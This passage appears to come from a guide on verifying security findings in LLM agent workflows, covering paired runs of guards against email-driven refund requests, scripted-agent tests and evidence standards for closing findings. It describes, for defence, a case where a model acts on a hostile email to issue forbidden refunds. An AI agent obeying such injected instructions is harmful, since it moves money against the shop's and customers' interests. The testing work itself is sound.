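Both runs are necessary because a refund can fail for reasons unrelated to the guard. The model may not have acted on the email, or the test may have used an order number that doesn't exist. If the refund succeeds without the guard and fails with it, and nothing else has changed, the guard is the likely cause of the failure.

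The best way to test a guard is to replace the model with a short script that requests the forbidden refund directly. Dantuluri and Sundi also used a scripted agent to test LangGraph's defaults. If the program blocks the request, its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. The test covers only the requests the script makes, so the script should include cases with somebody else's order, an excessive amount, a second refund for the same order and a check that times out.

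Each reason for closing a finding then has its own standard:

| Reason for closing | Evidence required | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| False report | Code or permissions that make the path or its effect impossible in the deployed version | A reviewer's opinion that the model wouldn't do it |
| Adequate guard | The guard's code, a successful pair of runs and a search for routes around it | An approval step in the graph |
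| Repaired | A complete new scan, and a repeat of the original test that the repair now blocks | The finding's absence from the latest report |
| Accepted risk | A named owner, a limit on the possible damage and an expiry date | A label such as "low risk" |

A finding can disappear from a report even if nobody has fixed the code. After a change to AgentSecGraph's detection rules, the number of candidate operations it found in the same five repository snapshots fell from 531 to 508. A team that compared only the totals might have mistaken the drop for 23 repairs.

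The record of a closed finding should list the evidence for closing it, including the program's version, the relevant permissions and the test date. If the shop closes the finding about order changes because `query_orders` has a read-only role, the finding should reopen when an administrator restores write access.
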